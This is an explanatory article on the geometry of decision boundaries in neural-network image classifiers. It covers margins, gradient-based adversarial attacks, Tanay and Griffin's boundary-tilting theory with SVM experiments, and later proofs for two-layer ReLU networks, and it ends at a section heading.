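# Decision boundary geometry in neural networks: tilting, curvature and similarity across models

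## Decision boundaries, distances and adversarial examples

A classifier is a function that assigns each input, such as a photograph, one label from a fixed list. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels consists of 784 numbers, so it is a point in 784-dimensional space. The classifier divides this space into regions by label, and the decision boundary is the surface between them. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported that accurate neural networks change their answers after changes to an image that a person can barely notice, if at all. The boundary must therefore pass very close to images that the network classifies correctly. Researchers have since used proofs, measurements and training experiments to study why it does so and what shape it has there.

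### Logits and margins

The last layer of a neural network produces one raw score per class, the logit, and the network's answer is the class with the highest logit. A further function, the softmax, usually turns logits into probabilities, but it preserves their order and so leaves the boundary where it was. Write f_i(x) for the logit of class i at input x. To compare two classes, subtract one logit from the other:

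F(x) = f_i(x) − f_j(x).

F is positive where class i outscores class j, negative where j outscores i, and zero where they tie. In *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification*, Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues (2018) define the boundary between each pair of classes as the set of inputs where F = 0. When there are more than two classes, a third class may outscore both i and j at a point where they tie, and crossing F = 0 there doesn't change the predicted class. The classifier's decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the two highest scores are equal.

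The margin of an input is its distance to the nearest point of the decision boundary. An input with a margin of 0.5 keeps its label under every change smaller than 0.5. For a linear classifier, a simple geometric formula gives the margin. Elsayed and colleagues note that computing it exactly is intractable for a deep network. It can still be estimated with little computation.

Suppose one moves from x by a small step δ. To first order F changes by ∇F(x)·δ, where the gradient ∇F(x) lists how fast F responds to each input coordinate. The step reaches the boundary when

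F(x) + ∇F(x)·δ = 0.

Many steps satisfy this equation. If F is positive, the shortest runs directly against the gradient, because no other direction lowers F as fast per unit of length. Its length is |F(x)| / ‖∇F(x)‖. With a logit gap of 4 and a gradient norm of 8, the gap closes at a rate of 8 per unit of distance, so the boundary should lie 4/8 = 0.5 away. With several rival classes, the estimated distance is the smallest of the values calculated for each rival. The logit gap alone doesn't measure distance because it depends on the scale of the logits. Multiplying every logit by ten raises the gap to 40 and the gradient norm to 80 without moving the boundary.

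The estimate is exact where F is linear. Elsewhere it can be too large or too small, because it uses the slope at only one point. With the same gap of 4 and slope of 8, the estimate is always 0.5, but the true distance depends on how the slope changes. Let t be the distance travelled against the gradient. If F falls as 4 − 8t − 16t², it reaches zero at about 0.31. If it falls as 4 − 8t + 3t², it reaches zero at about 0.67, and if it follows 4 − 8t + 5t², it never does. A gradient close to zero causes larger errors, because the quotient becomes very large even if the boundary lies just beyond a flat stretch. Elsayed and colleagues, who train networks to enlarge this quotient, add a small constant to the denominator and cap the loss to keep training stable.

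*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) partly corrects the error of a single linear step by repeating it, recomputing the gradient at each new point until the label changes. The total displacement is an upper bound on the margin, since the algorithm has found a crossing at that distance. The method is greedy, so it may miss a nearer crossing.

### Adversarial examples and how to measure them

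An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a classifier label it differently. Two measures of the size of the change are standard. The l2 norm is the change's Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each number in the input. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single number.

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 numbers between 0 and 1. Changing every number by 1/255, the smallest step that an 8-bit file can record, produces a perturbation with an l-infinity norm of about 0.004 and an l2 norm of about 1.5. Changing only one number, from 0 to 1, produces a perturbation for which both norms equal 1. The single-number change is therefore smaller than the change to every number by the l2 norm, but 255 times larger by the l-infinity norm. Neither norm tracks human vision well, and *Adversarial Machine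 Learning in Image Classification* (Machado, Silva and Goldschmidt, 2020) attributes the popularity of such norms to the difficulty of defining a measure that does. The choice of norm also affects the margin estimate, whose denominator is the l2 norm of the gradient for l2 distances and the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries for l-infinity distances.

The simplest attacks follow the gradient of the training loss (the penalty for wrong answers) with respect to the image. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduces the fast gradient sign method, which raises or lowers each pixel value by a fixed amount ε, depending on the sign of the gradient for that value. With ε = 0.007, about the smallest step in an 8-bit image, the method changed the label that GoogLeNet, a network for recognising photographs, gave to an image.

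Projected gradient descent replaces the single step with many smaller ones and moves the image back within the allowed distance from the original whenever a step takes it too far. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) found that runs from different random starting points often end at solutions of comparable quality, which is some evidence that the attack does not depend on a lucky start. The attack remains the usual choice for generating examples during training, according to *Improving Clean Accuracy via a Tangent-Space Perspective on Adversarial Training* (2024).

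Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a classifier still labels correctly under the strongest attack tried within a stated size. Goodfellow and colleagues used the fast gradient sign method with ε = 0.25 to attack a network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and its error rate was 89.4%. The error rate fell to 17.9% with adversarial training, which means making fresh adversarial examples throughout training and teaching the network to label them correctly. The adversarially trained network's robust accuracy at that size is therefore at most 82.1%, since a stronger attack could only lower it. Networks trained on digits with random noise of the same maximum size still had error rates of 86.2% and 90.4% under attack, depending on the kind of noise.

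In its general form, adversarial training solves two nested problems: finding the input change within the allowed size that raises the loss most, and adjusting the weights to lower the loss at that worst point. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* reports that training against the multi-step attack makes networks resistant to multi-step attacks. Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020) report in *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* that adversarial training takes up to fifty times as much computation as standard training, and that resistance to changes measured in one norm may not carry over to another.

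### The data manifold

Real images occupy very little of the space that contains them. An image made of 784 random pixel values will look like static, not a digit. Researchers therefore commonly assume that real inputs lie on or near a surface of much lower dimension, the data manifold. The codimension is the dimension of the input space minus the dimension of this surface.

Suppose the outermost ring of pixels is black in every image of a set of 28 by 28 images. The ring contains 108 pixels, so the images all lie in a 676-dimensional subspace, and the codimension is at least 108. Any further regularity in the images raises the codimension. Each border pixel supplies an off-manifold direction, one along which the data do not vary. Because the border pixels are always zero, a classifier can learn nothing from these images about how to treat them. A linear classifier could place any weight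 on a border pixel without changing its score on any image in the set, but an attacker can change that pixel, and the weight then affects the score.

*On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (2018) gives codimension a central role because a higher codimension means more directions in which a perturbation can leave the data. The black border is an unusually simple case, since the data do not vary there at all. If photographs lie on a manifold at all, it is curved and nobody knows its dimension, and the data probably vary a little in most off-manifold directions.

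### Why the boundary's position is a puzzle

A network can classify test images accurately even if some of them lie near a decision boundary. Whether some must lie near one depends on how far apart the classes are. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) measured the l-infinity distance from each image in four datasets to the nearest training image with a different label. Apart from a handful of duplicate or very noisy images, this distance was more than twice the size of the perturbations normally allowed in robustness experiments. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) describes the excess as severalfold. These findings cover finite samples, not every possible image. For these images, though, balls of the permitted size would not overlap between classes, so a boundary that avoids all the balls is possible.

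Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used DeepFool to find small changes that move test images across a network's decision boundary. They divided the l2 length of each change by the l2 length of the image and averaged the ratios over the test images. The average was 0.0019 for GoogLeNet. In an image with a typical pixel value of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, a change of that relative length, spread evenly, alters each number by about a quarter of one 8-bit step. The average was 0.023 for a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) concludes from these experiments that almost all test samples lie very close to the boundary. That seems fair for photographs, although the published figures are only averages. The conclusion is less well supported for MNIST, because one of the two digit networks had a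 ratio of 0.2, and a change a fifth as long as the image is not obviously small.

In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) use the term "adversarial examples paradox" for the fact that the classes appear to be well separated and yet to meet everywhere. As Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues observe, a network typically tolerates a lot of random noise before its label changes, so the boundary is near in certain directions and far away in most.

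### Two early answers

Szegedy and colleagues suggested, more as an analogy than a theory, that adversarial inputs might form a set that has extremely low probability but is dense, like the rational numbers among the reals. A test set would then almost never contain one, although every test input would have one close by. Tanay and Griffin give an example of such a classifier. It labels a number "plus" if it is a positive irrational or a negative rational, and "minus" otherwise. A real number drawn at random is almost certainly irrational, so the rule separates positive from negative numbers without error on any random test set, yet every number has misclassified numbers arbitrarily close to it. The example shows that high test accuracy is compatible with having adversarial examples near every input. It does not explain why training would produce such a rule, and Szegedy and colleagues suggested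 only the strong non-linearity of deep networks as a possible cause.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued the reverse, that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. A linear score w·x with n inputs and weights of average magnitude m shifts by εmn when every input moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign. The shift grows in proportion to n, while the l-infinity norm of the change to the input stays at ε. For the photograph above, with 150,528 numbers, ε = 0.007 and every weight of magnitude 0.01, the shift is about 10.5. If the signs are chosen at random instead, the contributions mostly cancel and the typical shift is about 0.03. The same calculation thus accounts for both vulnerability to an attacker and robustness to random noise.

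"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" attributes adversarial examples largely to linear behaviour in models. A linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s with 1.6% error had 99% error under the fast gradient sign method at ε = 0.25, so vulnerability does not require depth. As an MNIST digit was moved steadily along the attack direction, the wrong labels filled long unbroken stretches, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that adversarial examples lie in small pockets. The paper also compared a deep network with a shallow linear one on adversarial examples made for the deep network. Where both were wrong, the linear model chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for a highly non-linear model. The paper acknowledges that linearity does not explain all the shared mistakes.

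The linear account was generally accepted for a time, though Tanay and Griffin objected that the original score w·x also grows with n. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) proved, for one simple synthetic dataset, a bound that links any classifier's error rate to the average distance to the nearest misclassified point. On that dataset, even a classifier with a very small error rate must make mistakes close to typical inputs. The proof does not show whether the same is true of photographs, and Machado and colleagues wrote in 2020 that no explanation had yet been fully accepted.

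### Tilt, curvature and likeness

In Tanay and Griffin's account, the decision boundary can be flat and separate the classes on the data manifold, but lean so far that it runs close to the data off the manifold. This lean is called the boundary's tilt. Theorists have worked it out exactly for linear classifiers and proved related results for networks trained on low-dimensional data, while experimenters have looked for signs of it in deep networks. Curvature, the amount by which the boundary bends, is separate from tilt, since a surface can have either property without the other. Research on curvature includes theorems relating it to robustness, measurements of the boundary around real images, and training experiments that flatten the boundary to see whether robust accuracy rises. Researchers began to ask how similar boundaries are across models once Szegedy and colleagues found that an adversarial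 example made for one network often fools another. They study this similarity by comparing the labels that models give to the same inputs and by counting how often an attack on one model succeeds against another.

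## The proof that a linear boundary can tilt, and its test on support vector machines

Tanay and Griffin proposed that adversarial examples depend more on the direction of the decision boundary than on the number of input dimensions. For linear classifiers, they proved how close the boundary can lie to the data when its direction is badly chosen. They then trained linear classifiers with different amounts of protection against overfitting to see whether ordinary training produces such directions.

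### The case against the linear explanation

Tanay and Griffin objected to the linear explanation of Goodfellow and colleagues because the score w·x grows with the number of pixels, just as the effect of a perturbation does. The ratio of that effect to the score determines whether the perturbation can reverse the score's sign, and this ratio stays the same as pixels are added if the weights and pixel values keep their distributions.

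The test on MNIST digits used linear support vector machines (SVMs), which place a flat boundary to leave the widest possible gap between two classes of training examples. One SVM was trained to tell 3s from 7s at the usual 28 by 28 pixels, and another on the same digits enlarged to 200 by 200, with a little random noise on every pixel. Both had an error rate of 2.7%. Moving 99% of the test digits across the boundary required a perturbation of l2 length 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. The l2 length of an even change grows with the square root of the number of pixels, so both figures come to about 0.16 per pixel, and the altered digits look much the same at either size.

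The result is convincing for enlarged digits, but it doesn't rule out that images with more real detail are easier to attack. Interpolation makes each new pixel nearly a copy of its neighbours, so the new terms in w·x have the same signs as the old ones and the sum grows in proportion to n, the number of pixels. If the extra pixels held unrelated detail, their contributions would partly cancel, and w·x might grow only with the square root of n. An attacker's perturbation matches the sign of every weight, so its effect on w·x would still grow in proportion to n.

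A second counterexample is a task on which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. In each 100 by 100 pixel image, the left half is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. Tanay and Griffin trained an SVM on 5,000 images of each class, and it made no errors on the training images or on new ones. Its weights were close to zero on the left half and equal on the right. The shortest way to move an image with a black right half to the boundary is to turn that half grey, which changes 5,000 pixels by 0.5 each, an l2 distance of about 35. Going the same distance again turns it white. A person would change their answer at about the same point as the SVM.

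Goodfellow and colleagues claimed that linear behaviour in high-dimensional spaces is sufficient to cause adversarial examples. The half-noise task is a counterexample, since its classifier is linear and its space has 10,000 dimensions, yet it has no adversarial examples. It does not contradict their weaker claim that a linear model *can* have adversarial examples if its input has enough dimensions. Tanay (2018), in *Adversarial Examples, Explained*, adds that high dimension is not necessary either, because even in two dimensions a line can separate two classes and still run very close to both.

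Tanay and Griffin's remaining objection is that the perturbations do not look alike. Those that fool GoogLeNet on photographs are barely visible and resemble fine-grained noise, while those that fool a linear classifier on 3s and 7s are easy to see. Tanay and Griffin think the latter resemble the average 3 minus the average 7. Goodfellow and colleagues had seen much the same pattern and written that a person would not readily connect it with 3s and 7s. The resemblance Tanay and Griffin saw suggested a way to measure vulnerability.

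### Mirror images and adversarial strength

The size of a perturbation is a good measure of how remarkable an adversarial example is only when the perturbation is tiny, because a large enough perturbation produces an image that really does belong to the other class. Tanay and Griffin wanted one measure for perturbations of all sizes, and they built it from reflections in the boundary.

Take two classes, I and J, and a linear classifier whose weight vector w has length 1. The score

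s(x) = w·x + b

is then the signed distance from x to the boundary, negative on the side of class I and positive on the side of class J. Subtracting s(x)w from x gives the nearest point on the boundary. Subtracting twice as much gives the mirror image,

m(x) = x − 2s(x)w,

which lies equally far beyond the boundary. The classifier labels the mirror image with the opposite class and with the same confidence that it had in the original.

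Under Tanay and Griffin's strict definition, a classifier has no adversarial examples only if reflection turns each class exactly into the other. The half-noise task meets this condition because reflection swaps black for white and leaves the noise unchanged. Real classes hardly ever will, since reflecting a photograph of a cat in a flat boundary won't produce a photograph of a dog. Tanay and Griffin therefore measure how far a classifier is from meeting the condition, using the mean image of each class instead of every image.

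Write μ_I and μ_J for the two means. The nearest centroid classifier assigns each image to the class whose mean is closer. Its boundary cuts the line between the means in half at a right angle, so the mirror image of μ_I is μ_J. No other linear classifier has this property. For any linear classifier, the adversarial strength for class I is

arctan( ‖μ_J − m(μ_I)‖ / ‖μ_I − m(μ_I)‖ ).

The denominator is the distance from the mean μ_I to its mirror image, and the numerator is the distance from the mirror image to the mean of the other class. If the mirror image lands on the other mean, as with the nearest centroid classifier, the strength is zero. If the boundary passes very close to μ_I, the mirror image is also close to μ_I, and the strength approaches 90 degrees. The arctangent keeps the strength between 0 and 90 degrees.

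### Why strength equals the deviation angle

The deviation angle δ is the angle between w and u, the weight vector of the nearest centroid classifier. Like w, u has length 1, and it points from the mean μ_I to the mean μ_J. If the means are a distance 2R apart and the origin is at their midpoint, then μ_I = −Ru and μ_J = Ru. We assume the boundary passes through this midpoint, so b = 0.

Since w·u = cos δ, the score of μ_I is −R cos δ, and its mirror image is

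m(μ_I) = −Ru + 2R cos δ w.

The distance from μ_I to its mirror image is therefore 2R cos δ. The vector from the mirror image to μ_J is

Ru − m(μ_I) = 2R(u − cos δ w).

The expression in brackets is what remains of u after removing its component along w, and its length is sin δ. The distance is 2R sin δ. Dividing one length by the other gives

2R sin δ / 2R cos δ = tan δ,

and the arctangent of tan δ is δ. The calculation for class J is the same with the roles of the means exchanged, so a single angle gives the strength for both classes.

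The equality depends on the boundary passing midway between the means. Even an untilted boundary gives class I a strength near 90 degrees if it is shifted until it almost touches μ_I. *A New Angle on L2 Regularization* (Tanay and Griffin, 2018) showed that the average distance to the boundary is less sensitive to the boundary's position. For classes of equal size, and counting the distance as negative for misclassified images, the average over the training set is R cos δ. Shifting the boundary without turning it leaves this average unchanged, because one class gets closer by as much as the other gets farther away. Tilting the boundary reduces the average to half of R at 60 degrees and to about a twentieth of R at 87 degrees.

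### Tilting along a direction of low variance

A boundary that lies close to both class means would usually make many mistakes. If the scores within a class follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the mean is one σ from the boundary, about 16% of the class falls on the wrong side. A boundary can lie very close to the mean and still classify well only if σ is very small, meaning that w points in a direction along which the images hardly vary. Tanay and Griffin reach the same conclusion without assuming a normal distribution, as long as the class has no extreme outliers.

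To describe a tilt in such a direction, let z be a vector of length 1 along which the data vary little, and choose it at right angles to u. Any weight vector can be written as

w = cos θ v + sin θ z,

where v has length 1 and is at right angles to z. The angle θ measures how far the boundary leans along z, and tilting means raising θ while keeping v fixed. If φ is the angle between v and u, then taking the product of w with u gives

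cos δ = cos θ cos φ.

As θ approaches 90 degrees, so does δ, whatever the value of φ.

The extreme case is a direction z along which the data doesn't vary, such as a border pixel that is black in every digit image. If the data is centred, z·x is zero for every image, and the score reduces to cos θ (v·x). Tilting then multiplies every score by the same positive number, so no label changes, and the boundary can move as close to the data as one likes without causing new errors. In *Built-in Vulnerabilities to Imperceptible Adversarial Perturbations*, Tanay, Andrews and Griffin (2018) tilted a classifier of 3s and 7s by adding larger and larger multiples of a nearly constant direction to its weight vector. The test error stayed at 2.0%, while smaller and smaller changes along that direction were enough to make the classifier misclassify images.

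If the data vary along z, tilting the boundary changes some labels, and for normally distributed data we can calculate how many. Let p = v·x and q = z·x be an image's coordinates along the two directions. Treat the whole dataset as a single normal distribution centred on the boundary, with p and q independent and their standard deviations σ_v and σ_z. The label depends on the sign of p cos θ + q sin θ.

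Now divide each coordinate by its standard deviation, which turns the elongated cloud into a round one. In the new coordinates the boundary leans at a different angle θ′, and

tan θ′ = (σ_z/σ_v) tan θ.

Two lines through the centre of a round cloud, separated by an angle α, enclose a pair of opposite wedges that together hold a fraction α/π of the points. The points in the wedges are exactly those that the two boundaries label differently. Tilting from θ₁ to θ₂ therefore changes the label of a fraction

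(1/π) [ arctan((σ_z/σ_v) tan θ₂) − arctan((σ_z/σ_v) tan θ₁) ].

Tanay and Griffin give an example in which the variance along z is a millionth of the variance along v, so the ratio of standard deviations is 0.001. Tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees turns it only from 0.009 to 0.36 degrees in the rescaled coordinates. About 0.2% of labels change, which is the difference between those two small angles divided by 180 degrees. Over the same tilt, the distance from either class mean to the boundary shrinks by a factor of cos 9° / cos 81°, or about 6.3.

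Tilting the boundary further changes more labels. At 89 degrees the boundary is 57 times closer to the means than it was at 9 degrees, and 1.8% of the labels have changed. At 89.9 degrees it is 566 times closer, but almost 17% of the labels have changed. Tanay and Griffin conclude that a tilted boundary can have adversarial examples of arbitrary strength while performing almost as well as before. This is strictly true only for directions with no variance. For a fixed small variance, adversarial examples can only become so strong before accuracy suffers, though they can become stronger as the variance falls. Treating the data as a single cloud is also pessimistic, since it puts most of the data near the boundary. If there were an empty gap between the two classes, fewer labels would change, or none.

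Tilting is also compatible with the fact that networks tolerate random noise. In a space of 784 dimensions, a random perturbation typically has only about 1/28 of its length along any given direction. The noise would therefore have to be about 28 times as long as the adversarial perturbation to reach a nearby tilted boundary.

### When tilt is worth having

Tilt can also improve accuracy. The nearest centroid classifier uses nothing but the class means, and a boundary that takes account of how images vary around those means may separate the classes better. Tanay and Griffin therefore compare linear classifiers by both deviation angle and error rate. At one end is the nearest centroid classifier, with an angle of zero. At the other is the "label boundary", their name for the classifier with the lowest possible error rate (or the least tilted one, if several share it). They sort adversarial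 examples into types by where the classifier stands between and beyond these two:

- **Type 0** examples affect the nearest centroid classifier itself. They exist whenever the classes are not exact reflections of each other.
- **Type 1** examples affect classifiers that tilt no further than the label boundary. The added vulnerability may be the price of better accuracy.
- **Type 2** examples affect classifiers that tilt further than the label boundary. The label boundary makes no more errors and has weaker adversarial examples, so the extra tilt has no benefit.

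The label boundary can have any angle, so on some tasks the most accurate linear classifier may be heavily tilted. Its adversarial examples are then of type 1, however strong they are. Removing them would cause more errors on ordinary images, whereas type 2 examples can be removed without adding such errors. To identify the type, one therefore has to know how accurate a less tilted classifier could be, as well as how small the perturbation is.

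### Support vector machines that tilt

The proof shows that accurate, strongly tilted boundaries exist, but not why training would produce one. Tanay and Griffin suspected that overfitting was the cause, and tested this by varying regularisation, which is any method that discourages overfitting.

In an SVM, regularisation controls how strictly the boundary must fit each training example. A hard-margin SVM has to put every example on its correct side, while a soft-margin SVM may misclassify some of them to get a wider margin. The parameter C sets the penalty for those errors, so a low C means strong regularisation.

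They first spoiled the half-noise task by replacing 5% of the images in each class with pure noise. Nothing in a spoiled image indicates its class, so even the best classifier gets half of them wrong, for an overall error rate of 2.5%. The nearest centroid classifier achieves that rate, so its boundary is also the label boundary. Any strong adversarial examples on this task must therefore be of type 2.

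A soft-margin SVM had a training error of 2.2% and a deviation angle of 0.032 of a right angle, or about 3 degrees. A hard-margin SVM had no training errors and an angle of 0.97 of a right angle, or about 87 degrees. With 10,000 pixels available, the hard-margin SVM fit accidental patterns in the noise that sorted the spoiled images correctly but were useless on new images. By the cosine formula, its angle reduces the average l2 distance to the boundary from about 34 to about 1.6. Spread over the whole image, a distance of 1.6 changes each pixel by roughly 0.016, or four steps of an 8-bit file. The resulting perturbations were barely visible and looked like fine noise, much as GoogLeNet's do, although the classifier was linear.

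The hard-margin SVM maximised the margin, as designed, but the margin is the distance from the boundary to the *nearest* training examples. A direction that separates the few spoiled images can leave the *average* image much closer to the boundary than necessary.

The second experiment returns to 3s and 7s, using unmodified data. Tanay and Griffin trained SVMs at seven levels of regularisation, with C rising tenfold at each step from 0.00001 to 10. The deviation angle rose almost linearly with the logarithm of C, from 0.048 to 0.92 of a right angle (about 4 to 83 degrees). By the cosine formula, this increase brings the boundary about eight times closer to the average digit. Test error was lowest at C = 0.01. At the three highest values of C, training error approached zero while test error rose, the usual sign of overfitting.

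They also examined which directions the weight vectors leaned towards. After setting aside the direction between the class means, they sorted the other 783 directions by how much the training images vary along them and divided them into 27 groups of 29. At C = 0.0001, 0.001 and 0.01, the weight vector leaned mainly along directions of high variance. From C = 0.1 upwards, it leaned increasingly along directions of low variance and began to look noisy. It never leaned along the flattest directions, those in the last five groups, because the training images do not differ along them and an SVM therefore cannot use them to fit an image. The SVMs overfitted along directions with a little variance, where the approximate result for small variance applies, rather than along directions with none, where tilting provably does not reduce accuracy.

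Based on this evidence, Tanay and Griffin classify the adversarial examples at the lowest C as type 0, those at the next three values as type 1, and those at the three highest as type 2. Tilt and test error rise closely together as regularisation falls, although this result comes from a single pair of digits.

*A New Angle on L2 Regularization* extends the experiment to every pair of digits, with 81 levels of regularisation and 3,000 training images per class, and gives a reason for the pattern. In the usual training formula the weight vector may have any length, and l2 regularisation penalises long ones. Let d be an image's distance from the boundary, positive if the image is on its correct side. The SVM's loss for that image is

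max(0, 1 − ‖w‖d).

If the penalty is strong, ‖w‖ becomes so small that 1 − ‖w‖d is positive for every image. The average loss is then 1 minus ‖w‖ times the average distance, and training can reduce it only by increasing the average distance. That average is R cos δ, which is greatest when δ is zero, so the boundary becomes parallel to that of the nearest centroid classifier. If the penalty is weak, ‖w‖ grows until almost all of the loss comes from misclassified images, and the boundary turns in whatever direction corrects them.

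By the same argument, very strong regularisation can lead to very high error rates. The average distance doesn't depend on where the boundary sits between the classes, so little keeps the boundary near the middle. Weakly regularised SVMs tilted by different amounts for different pairs of digits, since a pair that is easy to separate, such as 0s and 1s, has fewer hard-to-classify images to overfit than 7s and 9s do.

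### Rescaled pixels

Regularisation kept the boundary upright only when the SVM worked on raw pixel values. Tanay and Griffin repeated the 3s and 7s experiment with two common preprocessing methods, each time choosing C for the best performance. Pixelwise normalisation rescales the pixels so that they all vary equally. The SVM's test error was 1.2%, a slight improvement, but converting its weights back to ordinary pixels gave a deviation angle of 0.95 of a right angle, more than any SVM on raw pixels had reached. PCA whitening finds combinations of pixels that vary independently and rescales them so that they all vary equally. Test error was 1.5%, and the weight vector was at right angles to that of the nearest centroid classifier, to two decimal places.

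This happens because the penalty applies to the rescaled weights. Suppose a pixel near the edge of the image has a standard deviation of 0.001. Normalisation divides its values by 0.001, so a weight of 0.01 on the rescaled pixel adds almost nothing to the penalty but is equivalent to a weight of 10 on the original pixel. In both experiments, a few pixels away from the digit, with very small but non-zero variance, dominated the weight vector. An attacker could change the label by altering pixels that do not touch the digit.

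Whitening made this effect extreme. Rounding errors had left traces of variance in directions that should have had none, and whitening magnified them. The distance between a digit and its mirror image was on the order of 10⁻¹⁸, so small that random disturbances would change the label as easily as deliberate ones. The classifier still did very well on normal test images. Tanay and Griffin note that setting a minimum variance for rescaling, as some practitioners do, would prevent this.

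These results fit the geometric account well, but the overfitting explanation less well. Tanay and Griffin count the adversarial examples after preprocessing as type 2. Their definition of type 2 requires a less tilted classifier with an error rate at least as low, and the reported experiments don't include one. The SVMs trained on preprocessed data made slightly fewer test errors than those trained on raw pixels. A boundary that ignored the nearly constant pixels would probably have done as well, but Tanay and Griffin did not train one. The experiments do establish that a low test error is not evidence of a small tilt.

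### The conjecture about deep networks

Three results are theorems about linear classifiers: the equality between strength and angle, the free tilt along a flat direction, and the formula for changed labels. The SVM experiments show that weakly regularised training does produce strong tilt, at least on the half-noise task and on digits. Tanay and Griffin then conjecture that the adversarial examples of deep networks are also of type 2, and that overfitting produces them through a non-linear equivalent of tilting.

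Their direct evidence for this is that the perturbations that fool GoogLeNet are faint and noisy, like those that fool overfitted SVMs. That is a reason to investigate, but quite different boundaries could also produce such perturbations. The formal argument does not apply to curved boundaries, which face different ways at different points and so have no single deviation angle. Tanay acknowledged in 2018 that the simple picture does not apply to state-of-the-art networks, whose boundaries are too convoluted to show in one plane, though he still regarded adversarial examples as a symptom of overfitting. Proofs for non-linear networks came later and rest on different assumptions.

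If overfitting causes adversarial vulnerability, regularisation should reduce it. Goodfellow and colleagues had reported that common regularisation methods, including dropout (switching off random units during training) and averaging several models, did not significantly reduce vulnerability. Tanay and Griffin argued that nobody yet knew how to regularise deep networks effectively, and that it might not be possible at all. The preprocessing experiments lend this some support, since a penalty on weights fails even for a linear classifier once the weights act on rescaled inputs, and the later layers of a network never act on raw pixels. But their argument also makes the conjecture hard to refute, because one can always blame a failure on the wrong choice of regulariser. Later experiments, including Tanay and Griffin's own on weight decay, test the idea more directly.

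The survey *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020) presents the link to overfitting as speculation. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) cites the work for its arguments against the linear explanation and for the idea that a boundary can lie close to the data along directions of low variance. It also notes that adversarial examples exist on the data manifold, which an account based only on directions leading off the manifold cannot explain.

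*On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (2025) provides newer evidence that excess capacity matters in linear models. It studies attacks that change the classifier's answer but not the true label. In simulations where a smaller set of hidden variables generates all the input features, the error from flipping correct answers grew with overparameterisation, roughly the number of adjustable weights beyond what the task requires. This agrees with Tanay and Griffin about linear classifiers but does not establish whether their account extends to deep networks. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) measured the boundaries of deep networks directly, but they still list the relationship between adversarial directions, curvature and overfitting as future work.

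## Proofs for networks trained on low-dimensional data

Tanay and Griffin's proof does not explain why training would tilt a boundary along a flat direction, but later theorists found a reason. If the training data have no component in some direction, a network's first-layer weights keep their random starting values in that direction throughout training, and those values tilt the boundary.

### Weights that training leaves alone

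Gradient descent, the usual way to train a network, changes the weights in small steps that lower the loss. For a linear score w·x, the loss on an image x depends on w only through w·x, so the step for that image is a multiple of x. If one pixel is zero in every training image, every step is zero at that pixel and its weight never changes. Likewise, the component of w in any direction perpendicular to all the training images never changes.

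Suppose training ends with a weight vector that has a component of length 1 along the data and an untrained component of length 3. If an attacker could move an image only along the data, an image with a score of 1 would be at distance 1/1 = 1 from the boundary. The whole weight vector has length √(1² + 3²) ≈ 3.16, so the true distance is 1/3.16, or about 0.32. The boundary is tilted by arctan 3, or about 72 degrees. Like any tilt along a flat direction, this does not affect test accuracy.

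Tanay and Griffin's SVMs avoided such a tilt because their weight penalty sets to zero any weight that doesn't affect the output on the training data. Plain gradient descent has no such penalty.

### From one weight vector to a network

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, extended the argument to networks with one hidden layer of m units:

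N(x) = Σ u_i max(0, w_i·x).

Each hidden ReLU unit computes a weighted sum of the input x, with weights w_i, and passes it on if it is positive. The sign of the network's output N(x) is the predicted label. Each training step again changes w_i by a multiple of x, so the part of w_i at right angles to the data never changes.

The theorems assume that the d-dimensional inputs lie exactly in a linear subspace of codimension ℓ. The coordinates of each w_i start as normal random numbers with variance 1/d, a standard choice. Training changes only the w_i, while the output weights u_i stay fixed at ±1/√m. The theorems allow any number of training examples, arranged in any way within the subspace.

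The off-data parts of the weights are still random after training, so they add up like random vectors. If k units are active at an input, the gradient of N there almost certainly has an off-data component of length at least √(kℓ/2md) when ℓ is large. With half the units active and nine tenths of the dimensions off the data, this is 0.47. To first order, an input with a score of 1 is therefore at most about 2.1 from the boundary, regardless of the number of dimensions. If each coordinate has size about 1, the input itself has length about √d, which is 28 for 784 dimensions and 388 for 150,528.

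A first-order estimate doesn't prove that the label changes, because units switch on and off along the way. A further theorem therefore constructs the perturbation. Add up the off-data parts of all the w_i whose output weight is negative, and subtract those whose output weight is positive. Random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly at right angles, so moving an input in this direction raises the weighted sum of each negative unit and lowers that of each positive one. The score falls until it changes sign. An input with a negative score has to move the opposite way along the same line. One line thus serves every input in the subspace, and only the distance along it depends on the input. That distance is at most

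8√2 · |N(x)| · (m/k′) · √(d/ℓ),

where k′ counts the active units that push against the current label.

The constants are loose. If k′ is a quarter of m and nine tenths of the dimensions are off the data, the bound for a score of 1 is about 48. This is more than the length of a typical 784-dimensional input, but only an eighth of the length of a typical 150,528-dimensional one. The theorem also requires ℓ to be at least 32(m − 1) log(m²d), which limits the network to three hidden units for images of 784 pixels and about 200 for the larger photographs. Melamed and colleagues regard this requirement as a limitation of their proof technique. The theorem still shows that, for a fixed score, the bound stays the same as the input space grows, while the inputs get longer.

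### Smaller starting weights and regularisation

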